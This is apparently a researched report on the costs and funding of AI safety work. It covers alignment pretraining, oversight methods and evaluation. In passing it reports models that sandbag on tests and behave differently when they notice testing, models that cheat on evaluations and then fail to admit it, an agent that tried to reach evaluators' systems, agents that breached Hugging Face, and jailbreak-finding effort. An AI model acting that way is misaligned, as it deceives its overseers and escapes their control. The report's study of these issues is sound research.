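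Safety training doesn't inevitably cause a large loss of capability. One model scored 31 points lower after it, but two others did slightly better on general tests. Some researchers still treat a loss as unavoidable, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that fine-tuning for safety "will inevitably" impose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss, which fits the evidence better.

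A common, stronger argument is that safety is profitable because business customers want reliability. A company that lets an agent into its accounts loses money if the agent invents an invoice or deletes the wrong file. Business customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue, but they buy capability and reliability together, so we can't tell from total sales how much they pay for each. The InstructGPT results show which answers labellers liked, but don't show what anyone would pay for them.

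To measure this, a developer would have to offer the same customers a model with and without its safety training. Anthropic sells a similar pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But those safeguards check live requests and are not part of training, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

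Reliability is also only part of safety. A customer benefits when a model stops inventing facts but gains nothing when it refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Even if businesses pay well for reliability, developers need another reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit people other than their customers.

### Changing the text a model learns from

Developers can also influence a model's behaviour through its pre-training text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The researchers added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

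The added text cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The benefit lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models then chose the misaligned option 9% of the time with the added text and 34% without it.

Each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, so training on 1% more text cost about $400. Generating the 5.5 billion tokens could have cost more. It would have cost $1,650 at 30 cents per million tokens, the price of the small OpenAI safety model in the previous section, and some of the models the researchers used were larger.

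A cheaper version worked nearly as well. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic, which added about 36 chip-hours, or $73. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the synthetic text throughout.

Nobody knows whether the method needs a fixed amount of text or a fixed share of the training text, and the cost to a frontier developer depends on which it is. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 36 trillion tokens would cost about $485 million to train, by the estimate in an earlier section. Adding 1% more text would cost nearly $5 million more, while adding half a billion tokens would cost about $7,000 more.

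The loss of capability may matter more than either sum. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers used synthetic text throughout training, and to 47% when they added it late. They call this a minimal safety tax. A frontier developer might disagree, since scores on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% with synthetic text throughout. But the researchers could afford only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

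The same researchers also used keywords to filter out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pre-training text, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. This lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, a smaller improvement than adding good examples, and reduced the average test score by only one point.

Filtering dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making pathogens, out of training data is meant to limit what a model can do for someone who gets past its refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* cites research in which thorough filtering left models with very little knowledge of the chosen topic. Filtering by keywords alone would remove many harmless documents, so a developer would probably want a classifier to check at least some of the text.

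A rough calculation gives the compute this needs. A classifier with $n$ parameters uses about $2n$ operations to read a token, while training a model with $N$ parameters uses about $6N$. If the classifier reads everything, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of filtering}}{\text{cost of training}} \approx \frac{2n}{6N} = \frac{n}{3N}$$

Filtering training data with a 4-billion-parameter classifier would add 19% to the cost of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but only 0.13%, or about $650,000, to the cost of the $485 million run. Filtering is therefore a much smaller burden for a frontier developer than for a university. Clearing most documents with a keyword list first could reduce both costs, because the classifier would have fewer to check. One filtered dataset can also be used to train several models.

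The effect on capability depends on what the filter removes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an early experiment in which removing documents likely to prompt harmful text slightly reduced the model's ability to predict language. Filtering out virology would presumably have little effect on a model's French but make it much less useful for vaccine research. A developer can switch off a check on live requests for a trusted laboratory, but if the training data was filtered, it would have to train the model on the missing text or sell a separate version.

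### Why debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI are missing

Some proposed methods are for models whose work people can't judge directly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider why three of these methods are not widely used.

In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, so the judge can reach a right answer they couldn't find alone. The method is more expensive than ordinary labelling because the models write several rounds of argument and a person must read them.

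However, the expense looks manageable. Suppose each debate adds 1,200 words to what the judge reads. At the labelling price from an earlier section, 11 cents per 50 words, the extra reading costs $2.64 and raises the price of a comparison from 67 cents to $3.31. A million debates would cost $3.3 million. If specialists earning $85 an hour spent 20 minutes on each debate, the total would be $28 million, or 0.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Time could be a bigger problem, since the specialists would need about 170 working years in total. Dung and Mai suggest that reward models could replace many of the human judges.

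Debate therefore goes unused more because it is immature than because of its price. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration in a highly capable general model, and they consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. A company has little reason to spend even $3 million on labels if it doesn't know that they will make its model more honest.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones, AI models solve the pieces, and the combined result helps train a stronger model. The person then uses the stronger model to tackle harder tasks. Dung and Mai say the method is not used because of the cost of having people divide up every task.

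Whether cost explains this depends on how much of the model's learning requires human input. If a specialist on $85 an hour needs ten minutes per task, 100,000 tasks cost $1.4 million, which any frontier developer could afford. A billion tasks cost $14 billion, almost three times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. In the strict version of the method, the model gains its abilities from these tasks instead of from pre-training, so the number of tasks could be enormous and cost is a convincing explanation. Cost is a much less convincing explanation for a version that only adds a final training stage to an ordinary model.

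Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2025, would be a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. The long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch with new methods.

No one can reliably estimate what Scientist AI would cost because no one has built it at scale. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A developer that sold only Scientist AI would also give up the market for agents. It could keep that market by using Scientist AI only to check an ordinary agent's plans, but it would then have to pay for a second large model.

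Cost and immaturity are hard to separate in this case, because a company that expects a method to produce a weaker product won't pay to develop it, so the method stays immature. Its absence from today's products doesn't prove that developers tried it and found it too expensive.

### Do the cheap methods fail together?

Developers often use several imperfect safety techniques at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. This helps little if the same condition makes them all fail. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

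To see how much real techniques overlap, they compared seven of them against seven "failure modes", or conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. One is that developers are unwilling to pay the safety tax. The other six are:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
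- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

Dung and Mai used argument, not experiments, to decide whether each condition threatens each technique, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their summary table is also inconsistent with their written reasoning in places. For instance, iterated amplification is free of deception and collusion in the table, but they describe both as possible problems in the text. The counts below leave out the safety tax, because including it would add a failure mode to every method that is expensive.

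| Technique | Is cost a barrier? | Other failure modes, by the table | Other failure modes, by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| RLAIF | no | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | 6 | 6 |
| Representation engineering | no | 2 | 2 |
| Debate | unclear | 5 | 5 |
| Iterated amplification | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Scientist AI | yes | 0, with 2 unclear | 1, with 1 unclear |

Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a weaker supervisor, such as a person, to train a more capable model. Representation engineering finds the signals inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them.

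RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, and RLHF avoids only collusion, because it uses no AI judge. A developer that combined the three would be adding safeguards that mostly fail in the same ways. The two most expensive methods have fewer failure modes on either count. So far, the judgements support the claim that choosing methods by cost concentrates risk.

Representation engineering doesn't fit that claim. It is cheap, yet by these judgements only early deception and dangerous generalisation threaten it. A developer that used all four cheap techniques would be exposed to those two conditions instead of five. Debate costs more than RLHF but has just as many failure modes. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training probably overlap because they all use feedback to adjust a pre-trained model. Developers may favour that approach partly because it is cheap, but other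 cheap techniques need not share its weaknesses.

A count of failure modes also can't show how likely the failures are. Suppose a shared condition occurs with probability $c$ and defeats three techniques at once. Otherwise each fails independently with probability $q$. The chance that all three fail is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^3$$

If each technique has a 10% chance of failing overall, the table would look the same whether $c$ is 8% or 0.1%. At 8%, $q$ is about 2.2% and $P$ is 8%, so the second and third techniques add very little. At 0.1%, $q$ is about 9.9% and $P$ is 0.2%, so they cut the risk by a factor of fifty.

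The comparison may also make methods that nobody has used at scale look better than they are. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on ordinary language models, some of them trained with RLHF. They can't yet run that experiment on a full Scientist AI. Dung and Mai treat Scientist AI as free of the problem because they see no particular reason to expect it there. A new design may also have its own failure modes that no one has identified.

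New evidence can also change how familiar methods are judged. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their training made a model more resistant to later training on harmful medical answers, so reinforcement learning may partly protect against emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding good examples to the pre-training text did not give this protection.

Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both techniques, because debate may expose a deceptive model. They think frontier developers are well placed to do this research. For Scientist AI and iterated amplification, they suggest public funding, since a private company that accepted such a high safety tax would risk falling behind its rivals.

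## What does safety testing cost, and who pays the testers?

A frontier developer can easily afford the computing power and skilled staff it needs to test a model before release, but delaying the release can cost far more than either. Outside testers depend on donations or taxes, and what they can do is limited by computing power, skilled staff and time.

Two outside testers have published many of the useful figures. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government.

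### Running the model

Standard tests of AI agents are cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) report that they ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, for about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 attempts at less than $2 each. Testing one agent on eight such benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Harder tasks cost more. One pass through a software benchmark with the most expensive of three models costs over $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), which warns that dozens of passes would be too expensive for many practitioners. That expense would hardly matter at OpenAI, where the median researcher's use of AI agents in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

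Low-cost tests can understate what a model can do, because they stop it before it has finished. At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual. On AISI's 71 short cybersecurity tasks, each model had five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The most it could use was

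$$71 \times 5 \times 50 \text{ million} = 17.75 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At $3 per million tokens, this would cost at most $53,000. The actual bill would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. With AISI's earlier limit of 2.5 million tokens, the maximum would be $2,700.

A larger token budget changes the result a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. A well-funded attacker wouldn't stop at the tester's limit, so the higher figure is the better guide to the danger.

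Tests of AI research ability also need chips for the agent's own experiments. When METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have cost much less.

### Paying people to do the same tasks

Testers often pay people to attempt the same tasks as the model, because a score means little if nobody knows how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR uses their completion times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it would complete in half its attempts.

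METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt tasks so that it can time them, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, so timing one person on such a task would cost about $3. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, which would cost $600 per person. A 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one.

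People also fail some tasks, and METR mostly uses the times of those who succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports 558 human attempts at two sets of tasks, of which 286 succeeded. At that success rate, three successes on each of twenty 160-hour tasks would cost about $940,000. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein, who works at METR, estimates that all the human attempts at METR's main set of tasks cost tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He says creating the tasks costs even more.

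Having few human completion times makes METR's results less certain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%, but changes the estimated speed of progress by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better for showing how fast models improve than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed danger threshold. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human sample is too small and biased to support METR's conclusions. More money could buy a larger sample, but it wouldn't answer Witkin's other objection, that the tasks are unrealistic.

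### Attacks, laboratory trials and delay

Testing a model's safeguards requires experts who try to break them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. If an expert earns $150 an hour, an increase from 10 minutes to 400 raises the cost of finding one jailbreak from $25 to $1,000. Showing that a safeguard is strong costs much more, because failing to break it in a day is weak evidence that a determined criminal would fail in a month.

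Testers assessing the risk of biological weapons may want to know whether a model helps untrained people do practical laboratory work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 volunteers each spend 40 hours in a laboratory, and that pay, supervision and materials cost $75 an hour for each volunteer. The trial would cost $300,000 and could take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model.

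Delay can cost far more than any of the tests above. METR reports that a time-horizon evaluation needs about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice, it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious results. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 5%, holding it back for two weeks would cost about $130 million in revenue.

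A developer avoids much of this loss if outsiders test an early version while its own staff finish the model. But the final version may be more capable than the one they tested. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks.

### Why testing gets more expensive as models improve

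Longer tasks raise the bill for model usage as well as for people. AISI gives rough numbers of tokens for tasks of different lengths, which imply these costs:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tokens an agent needs | Model usage at $3 per million tokens | One person's pay at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | thousands | about a cent | 83 cents |
| One hour | millions | at least $3 | $50 |
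| A 40-hour week | billions | at least $3,000 | $2,000 |

For a week-long task, one attempt by the model can cost more than one by a person. The tester can also reuse the person's recorded time when testing later models, but has to run each new model on the task, usually several times. Cheaper tokens would reduce the cost of these runs. AISI based these numbers on software and cybersecurity tasks, and individual tasks varied a lot.

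Testers have already had to replace tasks that became too easy. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

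Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that this may happen more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has responded by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic computer systems. These presumably take much more skilled labour than a list of questions, and Anthropic doesn't rely on them alone. It is also hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. In one experiment at AISI, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred a staff member's identity.

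Models that cheat on tests create more work for reviewers. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five broke the rules, such as by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted cheating less than half the time when asked. AISI therefore uses human reviewers alongside an AI monitor. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 2,375 runs, the review would take about 400 hours, or $20,000 at $50 an hour. One model also tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI has since strengthened their security.

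### Who pays for the tests

Developers pay for their own testing teams and for the computing power those teams use. British taxpayers fund AISI, which tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. (The next section covers the total budgets of governments and donors.)

METR relies mainly on private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the major AI companies give METR free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for its help testing their models. These credits become more valuable to METR as tests use more tokens, and they cost a developer little when it has spare chips.

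Donations don't pay for enough testers to cover every important model. In May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It says its capacity is limited and that it prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about risk.

### Can a developer pay its own assessor?

When a developer pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose it the next contract. The developer can also choose the assessor it expects to be most lenient. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for evaluating companies' models, but it still needs the companies' permission to examine unreleased models and internal records.

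METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much that permission matters. From August to October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In return, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

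Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an assessment worthless. But a listed company can't go without an audit, and its auditor works to established standards, can be sued for negligence, and can be inspected by a regulator. An AI developer that invites an outside tester usually has much more control over what the tester sees and publishes. Safety tests are also less settled than financial audits. Accountants broadly agree on how to count cash, but METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

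Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire testers. The fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, and could pay for more testers. The testers would still need a right to see the evidence.

### What legal duties add to the cost

METR has published a guide for developers' staff on four sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. Such rules raise a developer's costs only by requiring work it wasn't already doing, so a law requiring a test that the developer already runs voluntarily adds little beyond paperwork.

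Estimates of compliance costs can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the price of a test, because an industry group that opposes a law has a reason to count all of a developer's safety testing, and a government that supports it has a reason to count only the new paperwork. An independent estimate should subtract the cost of testing that developers would have done anyway, which is hard to establish without their internal records.

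Suppose, as a deliberately high estimate, that a law leads a developer to hire 20 more people at $500,000 each and spend $2 million on outside tests, for a total of $12 million a year. That is less than three hours of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, but 12% of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million. If the law also delayed each major release by two weeks, the delay could cost Anthropic ten times as much as the staff and tests.

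### Have automatic tests replaced human trials?

Cost has pushed outside testers towards tests that a computer can score. Rein says that paying people to attempt tasks lasting weeks or months would be expensive, and that METR has considered reusing work people have already done or having AI models judge the results. For the test on training a small language model, METR interviewed two experienced contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind past improvements, instead of paying people to attempt the task. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,400, for a 1% improvement, but METR considers this highly uncertain.

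Automatic scoring can make a model look more useful than it is. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Rein also describes a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by about 20%, though the programmers believed the tools had helped. The models in that trial are now old, but scores on software tasks alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

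Some tests still use human participants. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, each participant's time would cost $1,200, which is affordable for a small trial but not for running one on every new model.

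People also still have to design the tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff judged none of their ideas useful.

Automation works better for some other parts of testing. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for uncertain cases. It has also developed an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. This attack may be a tougher test as well as a cheaper one, since a program can keep trying for much longer than a human expert.

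## How much is spent on safety research, and by whom?

Donors and governments publish much of what they spend on AI safety, but most developers don't. Philanthropic funders will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and the UK government plans to spend about £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week, which suggests it spends several hundred million dollars every six months on chips for safety research.

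### Donors

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, estimates how much each gives to AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Smaller funders | about $25m | about $60m |
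| Total | about $550m | about $1.8bn |

Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the digest counts a quarter of that as AI safety funding. Some money also appears twice because funders give to each other.

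Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave nearly three quarters of the 2025 total, and its true share may be larger because the digest includes only its public grants. Some of this money supports training programmes, events, media and career advice rather than research.

Donations should more than triple in a year, but most of the growth comes from existing donors. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in many new large donors.

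### Governments and universities

Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and plans £60 million in each of the following four years. This money has to cover testing as well as research. DSIT describes the plan as maintaining current operations, but a fixed sum buys less as prices rise, and testing gets more expensive as models improve. Canada launched its own institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

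The UK institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million is available for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Only part of this is public money. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities, and OpenAI is giving $7.5 million, more than a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects are chosen.

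Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in the table, focuses on academics. Its $10 million AI safety programme made 27 grants in 2025, averaging about $370,000.

The UK institute's £60 million is about $76 million at $1.26 to the pound, so the institute and the philanthropic funders together should spend about $1.9 billion in 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent more than three times that amount on compute for training, research and its own use.

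### What developers spend

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. If that week was typical, about $360 million of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026 went to safety. This estimate is rough because the $5.93 billion includes some internal uses of Claude that Anthropic may not count as AI research.

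Safety's share of research compute depends on how one counts work that makes a model both safer and more capable. When compute served both goals equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. If such work took up, say, another 10% of its research compute, counting it as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 16%.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counting anything that improves capability at all as capability work. They want developers to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They admit that capability work is hard to define crisply, and estimate that even with stronger auditing the error could be about 6%. That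 could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That would make the figures more trustworthy, though the evaluators would still have to decide what counts as safety.

Compute can also be a poor measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A team that mostly reads transcripts of a model's behaviour may spend a lot on salaries and very little on compute.

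OpenAI reports that the weeks of work its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. This area gained more weeks than any of its other major research areas, both from new hires and from researchers who switched to safety. Growth picked up after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

The growth rate doesn't show how large the effort is. If total research time stayed the same, a 77% rise could take safety's share from 5% to 9%, or from 20% to 35%. The rise also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because one company measured labour and the other measured compute.

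### What developers publish

Published research is easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted in January 2026, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A Google model, Gemini Flash 3, used only the titles to estimate the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's publications changed over time.

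Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. This is surprising, because Anthropic has a reputation for putting more into safety than its rivals. But the fall may only mean that Anthropic began to write more about its products, such as its coding tool Claude Code.

The count gives a short blog post as much weight as a project that took a year. Comparing DeepMind's index of papers with the other companies' blogs is also unfair, because companies are more selective about what they post on their blogs. Rounding adds another error, because two posts that each have a 60% chance of being about safety count as two safety posts.

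Replies to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised a more serious problem. Developers keep most of their research on language model capabilities secret, so their publications can't show how they divide their research. A developer with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish all of its safety projects and 10 of its capability projects. Safety would then make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. DeepMind's figure also has a distortion in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with language models.

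The trends are therefore weak evidence about budgets. They do show what the companies chose to present to the public.

### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

The OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023 lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work into its other research. Later that month, *Fortune* reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the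 team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

*Fortune* relied on unnamed sources, and the head of any research team is likely to want more chips. But Leike had first-hand knowledge, and his public account fits the magazine's report.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its compute could have been small. The pledge covered a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023, and its use of compute has grown enormously since then. You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. Suppose that in 2023 OpenAI had secured one year's supply, and that its use tripled every year. Over four years, it would use

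$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$$

times that supply. A fifth of the original supply would be only 0.5% of the total. If OpenAI had meant to provide that amount in each of the four years, the share would be 2%. A promise that was easy to read as "a fifth of our compute" could thus have required a fortieth as much, depending on what OpenAI meant by "secured" and "over four years".

In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, over five times the estimated $360 million for safety. The gap in total budgets could be smaller, because those include staff pay and because "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic's safety category.

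### What outside researchers can afford

Anyone who pays for ordinary access to a model can test how it behaves, look for ways past its safeguards or have two copies debate each other. Training a probe or averaging a model's parameters requires access to its internals, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to ordinary customers. Researchers can use open models instead, as Lin, Huang and their colleagues did in the experiments on the alignment tax. The models they used had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

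Experiments on pre-training need a lot of compute as well as access. The Alignment Project's grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, which would buy between 31,500 and 630,000 chip-hours at $2 each if spent entirely on compute. The smallest grant would pay for one of the 20,000-chip-hour training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, and the largest for 31. Training a trillion-parameter model, estimated earlier at $485 million, would cost nearly 400 times as much as the largest grant.

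Public computing schemes help with moderate-sized experiments. Highways Magazine reports that the UK plans to expand its AI Research Resource 20-fold as part of £2 billion of spending on AI over four years. That money also has to cover courses, fellowships and AI in public services. Even if the full £2 billion went on computing, it would be about $630 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average week in the third quarter of 2026. Safety researchers would also have to share the chips with everyone else who studies AI.

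Developers also give outside researchers some help. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, provides a stipend, mentoring, support with compute, and credits for using its models. Fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). The credits let them study a model's answers but not inspect its parameters.

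Outside researchers may also fall behind in how much AI they can use in their research. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. At that rate, an average Alignment Project grant would cover one person's use for less than eight months.

All this gives academics a reason to choose methods that work on small models or need no model at all. The Alignment Project's fields include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where a researcher may need little more than time to think. Dividing the work between academics and companies this way could also be sensible. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing, while independent researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans and might matter if today's methods stop working. We don't know what academics would study if they had more chips, so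 we can't tell how much cost has changed their choices.

If cost pushes researchers towards cheap methods, it could also affect which methods developers choose. Developers would have more published evidence that cheap methods work, while an expensive method could remain untested even if it were better.

Some academics get access by joining a developer. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes several economists and philosophers who moved to Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. The median American professor in philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suspects that the chance to see inside the companies is even more tempting than the pay. They can do research that was impossible from outside, but their employer has some control over what they publish.

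### New money and its conditions

The next large source of money is likely to be the AI companies' own wealth. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's filing, cited in Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026).

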